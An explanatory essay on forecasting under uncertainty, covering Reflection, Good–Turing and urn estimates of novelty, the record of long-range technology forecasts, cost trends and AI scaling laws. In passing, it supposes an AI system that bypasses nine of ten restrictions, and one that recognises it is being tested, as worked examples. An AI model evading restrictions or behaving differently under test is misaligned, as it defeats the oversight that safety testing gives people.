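Someone who knows that a simple rule will beat their forecasts should change the forecasts now. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1995) defends a general principle of this kind, which he named Reflection. As Briggs roughly states it in *Distorted Reflection*, a person's current probability for a claim should equal the probability they expect to give it later.

For someone who is waiting for evidence, this follows from ordinary probability theory. If H is the claim and E is the evidence, then

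P(H) = P(E) × P(H if E) + P(not E) × P(H if not E).

A forecaster's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely each result is. This is often called conservation of expected evidence. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI system can do some dangerous task, and a test is due next month. The official thinks a positive result is 20% likely and would raise the estimate to 90% if it occurred. A negative result must then lower the estimate to 15%, because 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%.

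You can sometimes predict which way your probability will move, but the average change you expect should be zero. In this example, the official's probability is likely to fall, but the less likely rise would be four times as large, so the expected change is zero. If the official expected to be at 40% on average after the test, the right probability today would already be 40%. People often summarise this by saying that you can expect to be surprised but can't know in which direction, which is true only of the average.

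Logical inductors approximately satisfy the same condition in the long run. The probability they assign to a statement today is close to the probability they expect to assign it later, even when only more calculation will change it. A mathematician who plans to spend a year on a conjecture therefore shouldn't expect the year's thinking, on average, to make it look more likely.

Critics of Reflection, many of whom van Fraassen answers, use cases like Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens' song would ruin his judgement. He had no reason to adopt in advance the opinions he would hold while listening. Similarly, a forecaster who expects the excitement around a product launch to distort their judgement shouldn't raise today's estimate in anticipation. The principle works best when people expect their later selves to know more and to think at least as clearly. It also applies only to claims they can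 already state, which excludes inventions like MacIntyre's wheel.

### Predicting the win without the moves

The writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed cases like that of the club chess player and the world champion in his 2008 essay "Expected Creative Surprises". *Seq Rerun Expected Creative Surprises* summarises his point as a "weird balance" between unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes.

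If an observer gives each of the champion's 40 moves a 10% chance just before the champion plays it, the moves together carry about 133 bits of surprise. If the same observer gave the champion a 95% chance of winning, the win carries less than a tenth of a bit.

In a related essay, Yudkowsky imagines replacing the champion with a machine that picks each move at random according to the observer's probabilities. If those probabilities were well calibrated, the machine's moves would be about as surprising as the champion's. But the machine would play much worse, because the champion chooses moves that work together for reasons the observer can't see. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that creative unpredictability is "not like the noisy unpredictability of a random number generator".

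This supports forecasts of what a capable AI system will achieve, provided the forecaster knows the system's goal and how well it has done before. In chess, ratings summarize past results, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 91%. Someone who has seen an AI system bypass nine out of ten restrictions can expect it to bypass the next one, without knowing how.

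Research is a harder case because some of its goals may be impossible. For example, no one can prove that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, equals 2 if it is actually larger. A forecast of success on an open problem has to allow for this, and for the possibility that a true statement's proof is too long for anyone to find. A system's record on other problems helps only if those problems were about as hard, which is often unclear until someone solves the new one.

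### Counting what has appeared only once

A planner may face outcomes that nobody has described. Decision theorists call this unawareness, meaning that a person lacks the concept of an outcome, whereas someone who gives an event a 0.1% chance has thought of it. Zabell's *Predicting the Unpredictable* gives the example of a traveller who expects to see black crows in a new country and comes across a giant panda. A traveller who has never heard of pandas can't estimate the chance of seeing one, but can estimate the chance that the next animal will be of some unfamiliar kind.

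The simplest way to do this is the Good–Turing estimate, which grew out of Alan Turing's codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. His statistical assistant I. J. Good published it in 1953. The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is approximately

(number of kinds seen exactly once) ÷ (number of observations).

Suppose a government agency has collected 100 reports of AI systems misbehaving and sorted them into 34 kinds, 15 of which it has seen only once. The estimated chance that the next report will be of a new kind is 15/100, or 15%. Each of the 15 reports that are the only one of their kind would have looked new to someone who had read only the other 99. If the order of the reports doesn't matter, the latest report was as likely as any other to be one of those 15, and the next report should have about the same chance of being new.

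The method has done well on Shakespeare, whose known works contain 884,647 words, counting repeats. He used 14,376 different words exactly once, so about 1.6% of the words in a newly found work should be ones he had not used elsewhere. In 1987 the statisticians Ronald Thisted and Bradley Efron tested a 429-word poem that a scholar had attributed to him. The estimate predicts about seven new words, and the poem has nine. Many scholars doubt that Shakespeare wrote it, and if they are right, another writer's poem can contain words new to Shakespeare's works at nearly the rate predicted for his own.

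With 100 reports, the agency's 15% has a standard error of about five percentage points. A bigger problem is that the estimate depends on how the agency sorts the reports. If it treats every small difference as a new kind, it will have 100 kinds seen once and an estimate of 100%. If it uses only "accident" and "misuse", the estimate will probably be zero. The agency should choose kinds that call for different responses, and choose them before it starts counting. Even then, the estimate doesn't distinguish trivial surprises from disastrous ones.

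### An urn with a ball for the unknown

The Good–Turing estimate covers only the next observation, but a planner may want the chance of at least one new kind in the next ten. That requires a rule for updating the estimate after each observation. In the 18th century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a rule for a fixed list of t possible kinds. If n of the first N observations are of a certain kind, the chance that the next one is also of that kind is (n + 1)/(N + t). In 1838 Augustus De Morgan proposed adding one more entry to the list, for kinds not yet observed.

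Zabell describes De Morgan's rule with an urn that, in the simplest case, starts with a single black ball. Whenever someone draws a coloured ball, they put it back with another of the same colour. Whenever they draw the black ball, they put it back with a ball of a new colour. After N draws the urn holds N coloured balls and one black one, so the chance that the next draw adds a new colour is 1/(N + 1), or about 1% after 100 draws.

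This looks arbitrary, and De Morgan gave no clear justification. Zabell found one in the mathematician John Kingman's 1970s work on genetics. A forecaster who can't name the kinds in advance can still have beliefs about patterns, such as the first and seventh observations being of the same kind. If only group sizes matter, and not the order in which members arrived, Kingman's mathematics describes every consistent set of such beliefs. His natural choice for a forecaster with very little information leads to De Morgan's urn, except that the black ball can have any positive weight θ. The chance of a new kind becomes θ/(N + θ).

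De Morgan's weight of 1 would be a bad choice for the agency, because it predicts about five kinds in 100 reports and the agency has found 34. A weight of 17.5 predicts 34 kinds, with about 15 seen once. It gives a 17.5/117.5, or 15%, chance that the next report is of a new kind, the same as the Good–Turing estimate, and a 79% chance of at least one new kind in the next ten reports. An agency that prepared only for the 34 kinds on its list would probably soon receive a report of a kind it hadn't prepared for.

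Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies a more flexible version for cases such as a funding agency that wants to know whether the next project will produce something truly new. If the agency has seen k kinds so far, the chance of a new one is

(αk + θ)/(N + θ),

where α is at least 0 and less than 1. When α is zero, past discoveries make no difference and only the number of observations counts. When α is higher, each discovery is a sign that the field is rich, and the black ball gains weight. Schipper shows how to work out both numbers from the bets a person would accept. For instance, suppose α is zero and the person doesn't mind risk. If, after a single observation, they would pay exactly 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the next one is new, then their θ is 1.

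The economist Ulrich Witt objected that Zabell's approach handles only the mildest kind of novelty, because it assumes that the meaning of every outcome is known beforehand. Schipper replies that the approach leaves out meaning altogether. It describes only how often new things occur, which may be enough to set the size of an emergency budget but doesn't help decide what equipment to buy.

### Alternatives nobody has thought of

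The urn rules need many observations sorted into kinds. Scientists choosing between theories rarely have such data, and they often argue for a theory by ruling out its rivals. The philosopher Kyle Stanford, in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), argues that this method is unreliable because scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theories their successors accepted. His main examples are 19th-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each missed serious alternatives that the evidence of the time supported about as well as their own ideas. Stanford concludes that today's scientists have probably missed some too, at least in their most fundamental theories. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

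A safety team reasons the same way if it declares an AI system safe after ruling out every kind of harm it could think of. The team could reserve some probability for "something else". If it had divided 100% among three explanations as 50%, 30% and 20%, reserving a quarter would reduce them to 37.5%, 22.5% and 15%. But the team can't properly update the reserved quarter when test results come in. Updating requires knowing how likely the results would be if "something else" were true, and nobody can work that out for an explanation nobody has stated.

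Stanford's argument also depends on past failures being a good guide to present ones. Science now employs far more people than in Darwin's day, and they may search the alternatives more thoroughly, but they may also all have had similar training and so miss the same things. I think Stanford's historical cases are good evidence that lists of explanations are often incomplete, but they are too few and too deliberately chosen to supply a percentage.

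### Making room for a new possibility

When someone does think of a new possibility, they have to lower the probabilities of the old ones to include it. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this, called reverse Bayesianism, in which the old possibilities keep the same odds relative to one another. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 60% chance that bad training data caused an AI system's failure and a 40% chance that unclear instructions did. A colleague then suggests that the system had recognised it was being tested, and the investigator gives this explanation 25%. The old explanations drop to 45% and 30%, still in the ratio of three to two. This reverses ordinary Bayesian updating, which rules possibilities out and scales up the rest.

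The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new idea should get, so the 25% has to come from somewhere else. The urn rules of De Morgan and his successors do set that probability, and Schipper shows that they also keep the old odds unchanged. But he finds that assuming order doesn't matter is not enough by itself to guarantee that the old odds stay unchanged.

Thinking of a new possibility should sometimes change the odds between the old ones. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson describe a man who sees his partner going into his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair and are not just good friends. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for him. A party would also explain the lie, so the suggestion makes the affair less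 likely without making the friendship less likely, and it may even make the friendship more likely. A new discovery in mathematics or AI can similarly change what people think their old evidence showed.

*Beyond Uncertainty* starts from the puzzle that new ideas take people by surprise, yet people also seem to learn which situations are likely to produce them. For example, people expect more unfamiliar things on their first day in a foreign country than on their walk home from work. This knowledge can justify keeping some money or staff in reserve, but it isn't enough to fully calculate the best plan, because that would require knowing the value of outcomes the planner hasn't thought of.

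### When the source of discoveries changes

Good–Turing and the urn rules both assume that the observations keep coming from the same source. Schipper calls this sampling in "similar" circumstances, and accepts that what counts as similar depends on one's point of view. A funding agency may treat its laboratories as interchangeable, while an inventor will insist that their discovery was a special case. He also accepts that a radical discovery may change the circumstances permanently.

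The rules ignore the order of the reports, so they can miss a change that is obvious from the dates. Suppose all 15 of the agency's one-off kinds turned up in the last 20 reports. The estimate would still be 15%, although three-quarters of the recent reports were new. If order really didn't matter, the chance of all 15 falling in the last 20 reports would be less than one in a trillion, so the agency should conclude that something has changed, perhaps because a new type of AI system has come into use. It could then use only the last 20 reports and estimate 75%, but with a standard error of about ten percentage points. An estimate from a shorter record adapts faster but rests on less evidence, and there is no general rule for where to cut the record.

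It is easier to adjust a forecast for AI that speeds up research than for AI that changes the kind of research being done. If AI systems made the same kinds of attempt as people but ten times as quickly, a forecaster could keep the same urn and draw from it more often. With a weight of 17.5 and 100 observations so far, the next ten draws should produce about 1.4 new kinds and the next 100 about 11. The increase is less than tenfold because, under these rules, new kinds get rarer as the urn fills with familiar colours.

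A better method of research could instead make new kinds more common. If AI systems try things that people never tried, a count of human discoveries is very weak evidence of what the systems will find. The agency could notice this change after perhaps a few dozen reports, but by then it would already have had to deal with the new kinds of failure. To allow for the change before it happens, the agency would have to estimate how likely it is from other evidence, such as what AI companies plan to build.

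## The record of long-range technology forecasts

Informed people's expectations are one source of evidence about future discoveries. Governments, think tanks and science fiction writers have published lists of future technologies since at least the 1960s, often for the year 2000, so researchers can now check how many of those technologies arrived. Most of the predictions are date forecasts, which Popper's argument doesn't rule out. The checks have found that between 14% and 76% of the forecasts were right. Much of that range comes from differences in the graders' rules rather than in the forecasters' skill.

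### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the military strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which drew on five years of work at Kahn's think tank, the Hudson Institute. The book lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds rate each item from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), with 3 meaning "Not Yet". About 45 of the 100 items had an average rating of 2 ("Okay") or lower, which counted as accurate.

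About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, while in every other field less than about half were. The best-rated forecasts included cheap, high-capacity communication and satellite broadcasts to homes, and the worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright suggests that computers and communication equipment were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so the forecasters had a trend to follow.

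The averaging rule has some odd effects. If seven judges said "Okay" and one said "Not Yet", the average would be 2.125 and the item would fail, although seven of the eight thought it had happened. If four said "Bingo" and four said "Not Yet", the item would pass. The 45% is therefore a rough figure.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, re-examined the list for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy to assess how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at odds between 1:5 and 5:1, equivalent to probabilities from 17% to 83%. This suggests that they gave each item on the main list a probability above 83%. If they gave every item 90% and 45 of them happened, their average Brier score would be 0.45,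 much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident, though he notes that they also deny trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

### How close a date has to be

Albright's judges decided only whether something had happened by 2000. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also tested the timing of about 300 technology forecasts. They counted a forecast as successful only if the event came within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, give the study's success rates as 38–39% for forecasts of up to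 ten years and 14% for longer ones.

Open Philanthropy then paid for a follow-up on longer forecasts. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same 30% rule to forecasts of ten years or more from 16 reports, which covered population and the economy as well as technology. Of the 435 forecasts that the team could verify, 152 (35%) succeeded. The success rate was 37% for technology and 18% for the economy. It was nearly the same for ten-year forecasts (34%) as for those of more than twenty years (36%).

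The similar success rates at ten and 25 years don't imply equal skill, because the 30% rule allows a larger error on longer forecasts. It allows three years either way on a ten-year forecast and nine on a thirty-year one. In Mullins's model of random guessing, a guess succeeds 12% of the time at ten years and 32% at thirty. By that standard, the ten-year forecasts did nearly three times as well as guessing, while those of more than twenty years did only slightly better, if at all.

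The statistical test in Mullins doesn't support its conclusion that every forecasting method beat an uninformed guess. A method failed the test only if there was strong evidence that it was worse than guessing. Expert forecasts succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 21% for the random guess, but passed because the gap could have been due to chance. The 21% is also too low, because it averages over forecasts of one to 36 years and the study included none shorter than ten. Leaving out the shorter ones raises the figure to 25%. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, doesn't find the random-guess models in either study convincing.

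Mullins also found that long-range forecasts of events that did happen were as likely to be too early as too late. The comparison leaves out events that had not happened, since they have no date to compare with the prediction. Excluding a few extreme cases, the study had 423 forecasts, and 187 of the predicted events had not happened when they were checked. Most of these forecasts were presumably too early or wrong altogether, so the forecasters as a group expected too much too soon. In *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser reports a similar impression from reading many old predictions. He thinks futurists are fairly good at judging what is technically feasible but often too optimistic about when it will arrive.

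The team left out 326 usable forecasts that it couldn't verify with the time and information it had. The success rate would have been 20% if all of those had failed and 63% if all had succeeded. Neither extreme is likely, but forecasts that are hard to check may well succeed at a different rate from those that are easy to check.

### Whether and when

Fye and colleagues tested nine features of a forecast and found that only its time horizon and its method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were the most accurate overall, but experts produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened. They conclude that experts are best at predicting *whether* something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting *when*. One plausible reason is that an engineer may know a device is possible without knowing how long funding and testing will take,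 while a trend line gives a date, but only for things that people have been measuring.

The follow-up supports the claim about timing but not the claim about experts. In Mullins's data, 19 of the 58 events forecast by experts had happened by the time of the check (33%), compared with 52 of the 78 forecast from quantitative trends (67%). For the events that did happen, the experts' dates were off by ten years on average and the trend forecasts' dates by about five.

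This is also weak evidence against experts, because the study can't separate the effect of a forecasting method from the difficulty of its subject. Almost all of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, and many were about inventions that might never arrive. Many of the quantitative forecasts were about things like the size of cities, and a growing city will eventually reach almost any forecast size. Even among the quantitative reports, success rates ranged from 20% for one on agriculture to 68% for one by NASA.

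### Military technology for 2020

Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, found a much better record. They collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article and an adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average grade was 0.76. As in Albright's study, forecasts about information were the most accurate. Those about sensing, communication, command and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

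Kott and Perconti's test was easier to pass than the one Fye and colleagues used. They counted a forecast as entirely true if, by 2020, a prototype anywhere in the world had passed its tests, the system was on sale, or somebody was using it, even experimentally. If a technology predicted in 2000 for 2020 had arrived in 2005, it would have passed this test but failed the 30% rule, which would require it to arrive between 2014 and 2026. Accepting prototypes may also help explain information technology's lead, if software and sensors are easier to turn into a working prototype than a new kind of gun.

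Kott and Perconti graded harshly in one way, by changing forecasts that a technology might be available if research went well into plain statements that it would be. The score is 81% if a forecast has to be at least half true, and their figures imply 73% if it has to be more than half true. The score rises to 89% if a forecast only has to point to a line of research that has advanced and is still active.

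A list of forecasts with a good average can also contain contradictions that matter to a planner. One forecast was that an aerial gunship would carry an electromagnetic gun, and another was that no ground or air platform would have one. At most one of these could be right, and the average doesn't help the planner choose between them.

| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as right | Share right |
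|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | 33 | Average rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Part of about 300 | 11 or more | Event within 30% of the forecast's length | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 | 10 or more | Event within 30% of the forecast's length | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | About 20–30 | Tested prototype, sale or trial use by 2020 | 76% (average score) |

Kott and Perconti also describe a small study with a clearer baseline. In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine developments in mental health care would happen within the next thirty years and that nine others would not. They were right about 13 of the 18, or 72%. Someone tossing a coin for each would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so this is some evidence of skill, though from very few questions.

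### How graders move the score

Anyone grading an old forecast must first decide what it meant. A 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 is easy to check (the figure was about 370). Muehlhauser contrasts such forecasts with a 1964 prediction that "a central data storage facility with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The early internet might qualify if "wide access" means thousands of people, but if it means billions, the forecast was decades too early.

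Mullins's team gave vague words fixed meanings. "Soon" meant within five years and "substantial" meant more than 30%. The team treated "likely" and "probably" as "will", and threw out forecasts that used "may" or "could". This makes grading consistent, but it is unfair to careful forecasters. If a forecaster uses "likely" to mean 70% and is perfectly calibrated, the team would count 30% of those forecasts as mistakes.

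Karnofsky's *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022) gives the most favourable reading of the record. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade technology predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, most of them made thirty or more years ahead. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction. About half of Asimov's and Clarke's predictions were correct, and about 35% of Heinlein's. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, whose predictions were often detailed and far from obvious, but thought Heinlein's record looked really bad.

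These percentages leave out predictions that Arb graded as ambiguous or near misses. If a writer made 100 predictions, of which 40 were right, 40 were wrong and 20 were in between, leaving out the 20 gives a score of 50%. Counting them as wrong gives 40%, and counting them as right gives 60%. Karnofsky accepts that there is no clear benchmark for a "fine" track record and that other readers could reasonably disagree.

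The gap between lenient and strict grading is widest for the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted very fast progress in computing and medicine. His supporters say he was right 86% of the time, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as nearly correct because they were off by a year or two. A stricter grader, using a published list that supporters have cited for this claim, would accept only 4 of 59 predictions as written, or 7%. Some of those four were easy predictions, such as cochlear implants being in wide use by 2019. By the same standard, about 3% of the predictions in roughly the first half of the physicist Michio Kaku's book *Visions* (1997) were correct.

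The way grades are combined also affects how accurate a forecaster appears. When volunteers graded 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, about 12% of their individual grades were "true", but only three predictions had an average grade that rounded to "true". Karnofsky rates Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine".

Which kind of grading is right depends on how the forecast will be used. A forecast that gets the direction right but the date wrong by ten years can still help someone choose which fields of research to fund. Someone who must have a safety rule ready before a technology arrives needs a more accurate date, so for them the stricter scores are the relevant ones.

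Graders can even disagree about how many predictions a text contains. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* used AI models to extract and grade predictions from an Asimov newspaper article that Arb had already covered. The number of predictions GPT-4o found ranged from 6 to 17 across runs. In a typical set of results, ten predictions matched Arb's, and seven of those got the same grade. The models generally graded more harshly than Arb.

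### Easy questions and lucky survivors

A forecaster can also get a high score by choosing easy questions. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were very easy, such as that nobody would invent time travel. Arb rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on), which helps, although those ratings are also subjective. The economist Bryan Caplan has reported winning all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly by betting against people who had made extreme claims. This strategy takes good judgement, but it won't reveal a major change until the change is already likely.

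Survivorship bias is harder to correct for. If 1,000 people guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions at random, about one of them will get all ten right and may become famous for it. Someone who makes 500 predictions and gets only 4% right will still have 20 successes to advertise. Partly to avoid this problem, Karnofsky chose authors who were famous for their fiction rather than for being right. Open Philanthropy chose the reports in Mullins's study partly for their analytical rigour, so their forecasts may be better than the average forecast of their time.

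These problems make the percentages unreliable as base rates. A planner can't use the figure for twenty-year technology forecasts to conclude that 37% of a new list of AI capabilities will arrive on time. There is better support for the finding that forecasts about computing are more accurate than those about other fields. Albright found this, as did Kott and Perconti, and Fye and colleagues found the same for computers and robotics. Comparisons within each study are also more reliable than comparisons between studies, because the same graders applied the same rules to both groups of forecasts.

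### What the lists left out

All of these studies start from predictions, so they measure precision (the share of predicted innovations that arrived) but not recall (the share of important innovations that were predicted). About 45 of the 100 innovations on Kahn and Wiener's list arrived, a precision of about 45%. If 60 important innovations appeared between 1967 and 2000, the list's recall was about 75%, but if 450 appeared, it was only about 10%.

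Kott and Perconti suggest that failing to foresee important technologies may be a far more profound limitation than the difficulties of grading forecasts. They warn that a country that fails to foresee an important weapon could face a catastrophic surprise from an enemy that has it. They recommend research on such omissions, but it would be hard to do well. Someone who had not seen the forecasts would have to list the important technologies that arrived, because anyone who had seen the forecasts would tend to remember the technologies that matched. The researchers would also have to decide how specific a match should be, since some forecasts are as broad as Kahn and Wiener's "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which almost any new form of exercise would match.

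Some omissions are due to neglect rather than a lack of concepts. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, have published two reports on forecasting disruptive technologies. In the second, they argue that people had information that might have averted surprises such as the attack on Pearl Harbor if anyone had acted on it. Better searching could fix omissions of this kind, but it wouldn't help forecasters predict an invention like MacIntyre's wheel, for which nobody yet had the concept.

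Even a correct forecast can leave out a technology's effects, as in Deutsch's example of nuclear power. Muehlhauser's impression in *Futurism's Track Record* is that futurists, like everyone else, have shown little ability to predict the long-term social consequences of new technologies. "Pervasive business use of computers" was among the best-rated items on the 1967 list, but a regulator could not have foreseen ransomware from it.

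The first of the two reports, the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), argues that a forecast doesn't have to be accurate to be successful. For example, a warning that leads people to prevent a disaster will look wrong afterwards. But a list of forecasts can lead people to prepare only for what is on it. If an AI company names five dangerous capabilities in its safety policy and all five appear when it expected, every forecast will have been correct, even if a sixth, unlisted capability does most of the harm.

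## Extrapolating measured trends in AI

Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were most accurate for computers and communication, where costs were already falling when they wrote their list. Trend extrapolation uses existing trends like these to make forecasts. The forecaster measures something for several years, fits a curve and extends it to predict either the value at a future date or the date when it will pass a given value. The method works only while new inventions keep arriving at about the usual rate.

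### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Economists use "Moore's law" more generally for the rule that a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year. Theodore Wright proposed an older rule in 1936, based on aeroplanes, in which the cost falls by the same percentage each time total production to date doubles. If c is the cost of one unit, t is time and x is the total number made so far, the two rules are

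c = B·e^(−at) (Moore) and c = B·x^(−w) (Wright),

where B, a and w are constants that differ between technologies. With w = 0.32, for example, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%.

If Wright's law correctly explains why solar panels get cheaper, a government can bring the price down sooner by buying more of them. Under Moore's law, the price falls over time regardless of how many it buys, so the government may as well wait.

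Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both rules on 62 technologies, including transistors and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a rule only to data up to some past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law made the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A third rule, which combined the two, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

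Moore's and Wright's laws perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially. If total production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, then the cost falls by 20% every two years, a constant rate of decline, as Moore's law predicts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that the two laws' errors usually have the same sign and a similar size, so agreement between them is only weak evidence that a forecast is right.

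The forecasts lose precision quickly. Nagy and colleagues used solar data ending in 2009 to project that electricity from a home solar system would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, they projected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

### How fast the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculated how wide such ranges should be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed average amount plus a random shock, and the next year's change starts from the resulting level. Many earlier studies treated a bad year as a temporary departure from a fixed line, which makes long forecasts look more certain than they are.

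Let K be the typical size of a yearly shock, and suppose the forecaster estimates the average change from the last m yearly changes. The variance of the error t years ahead (its average squared size) is then

K² × (t + t²/m).

The first term comes from the t future shocks, whose variances add up. The second comes from error in estimating the average change. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster multiplies that average by t, which multiplies the variance by t².

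Seven years of data give m = 6. The bracket is then 2 + 4/6, or about 2.7, for a forecast two years ahead, and 10 + 100/6, or about 26.7, for one ten years ahead. Forecasting five times as far ahead therefore gives ten times the variance and about 3.2 times the typical error. Most of the variance at two years comes from future shocks, but more than 60% of it at ten years comes from error in the estimated slope.

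The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few changes. To allow for that, Farmer and Lafond multiply the result by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 5/3 here and raises the two figures to 4.4 and 44.4. If the estimate of K is 10%, the typical error is a factor of about 1.2 after two years and nearly 2 after ten.

Hindcasts on 53 technologies matched the theory well once Farmer and Lafond allowed for shocks that partly carry over into the next year. But they had dropped 13 other technologies whose improvement over the whole record was not statistically significant, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Someone forecasting halfway through those records wouldn't have known which technologies to drop, so forecasts of a trend in progress probably have larger errors than these hindcasts.

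Extrapolating trends can also underestimate progress. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test on six energy technologies in which expert judgement, Moore's law and Wright's law all tended to predict smaller cost reductions than happened.

### Scaling laws

The nearest equivalent of Wright's law in AI is a scaling law, with computing power and data in place of total production. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It gives every possible token a probability, and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This is the logarithmic score that forecasters use. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the loss falls along a smooth curve as models get more parameters (adjustable numbers), more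 data and more computing power.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave a widely used version in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). For a model with N parameters that has trained on D tokens, they estimated

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

in natural-logarithm units of about 1.44 bits each. The 1.69 is surprise that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. (Other researchers later refitted the constants and got somewhat different values.)

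Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for a model of that size trained on that much data. Using ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data would take about a hundred times the computing power and lower the loss to 1.81. This means the probability the model typically gives to the right token would rise from about 14% to about 16%.

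Forecasts of this kind can be very accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power as GPT-4.

But a planner learns very little from knowing that 14% will become 16%. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and an ability may affect only a tiny fraction of that text. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model goes from giving the right answer a 10% probability to giving it 100%. Its loss on those tokens falls by 3.3 bits, but its average loss falls by only 0.0003 bits, which is too little to see in the loss curve even though the model has learned to add.

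### The dispute over sudden abilities

Addition was one of the early surprises. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic reported that versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version was right 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%. The same year, Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

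In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time will get the whole answer right about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per token it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. Per-token accuracy can therefore improve steadily while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit instead, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

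This explains many of the jumps well, but it helps forecasters less than it first appears to. Planners usually care whether the whole answer is right, since a program with one wrong line may not run. Also, partial credit can only be given for tasks that somebody has already thought of and written down.

Later researchers therefore tried to predict test scores. Akshita Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI trained a series of small models with about 1% of the compute used for two large ones, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, they report using the small models to predict the large models' accuracy to within two percentage points on four multiple-choice tests. On four other tests, the average error was 6.9 points.

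In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined published data and found that task performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases, and that small changes in the set-up could alter the pattern completely. Jakub Krajewski and colleagues at Apple disagreed later that year, and found that predicting test accuracy directly from training compute worked better than predicting the loss first and then accuracy from the loss. Both groups studied existing tests and models trained by a known recipe. By 2026 companies were getting much of their progress from training done after the text-prediction stage, which these curves don't cover.

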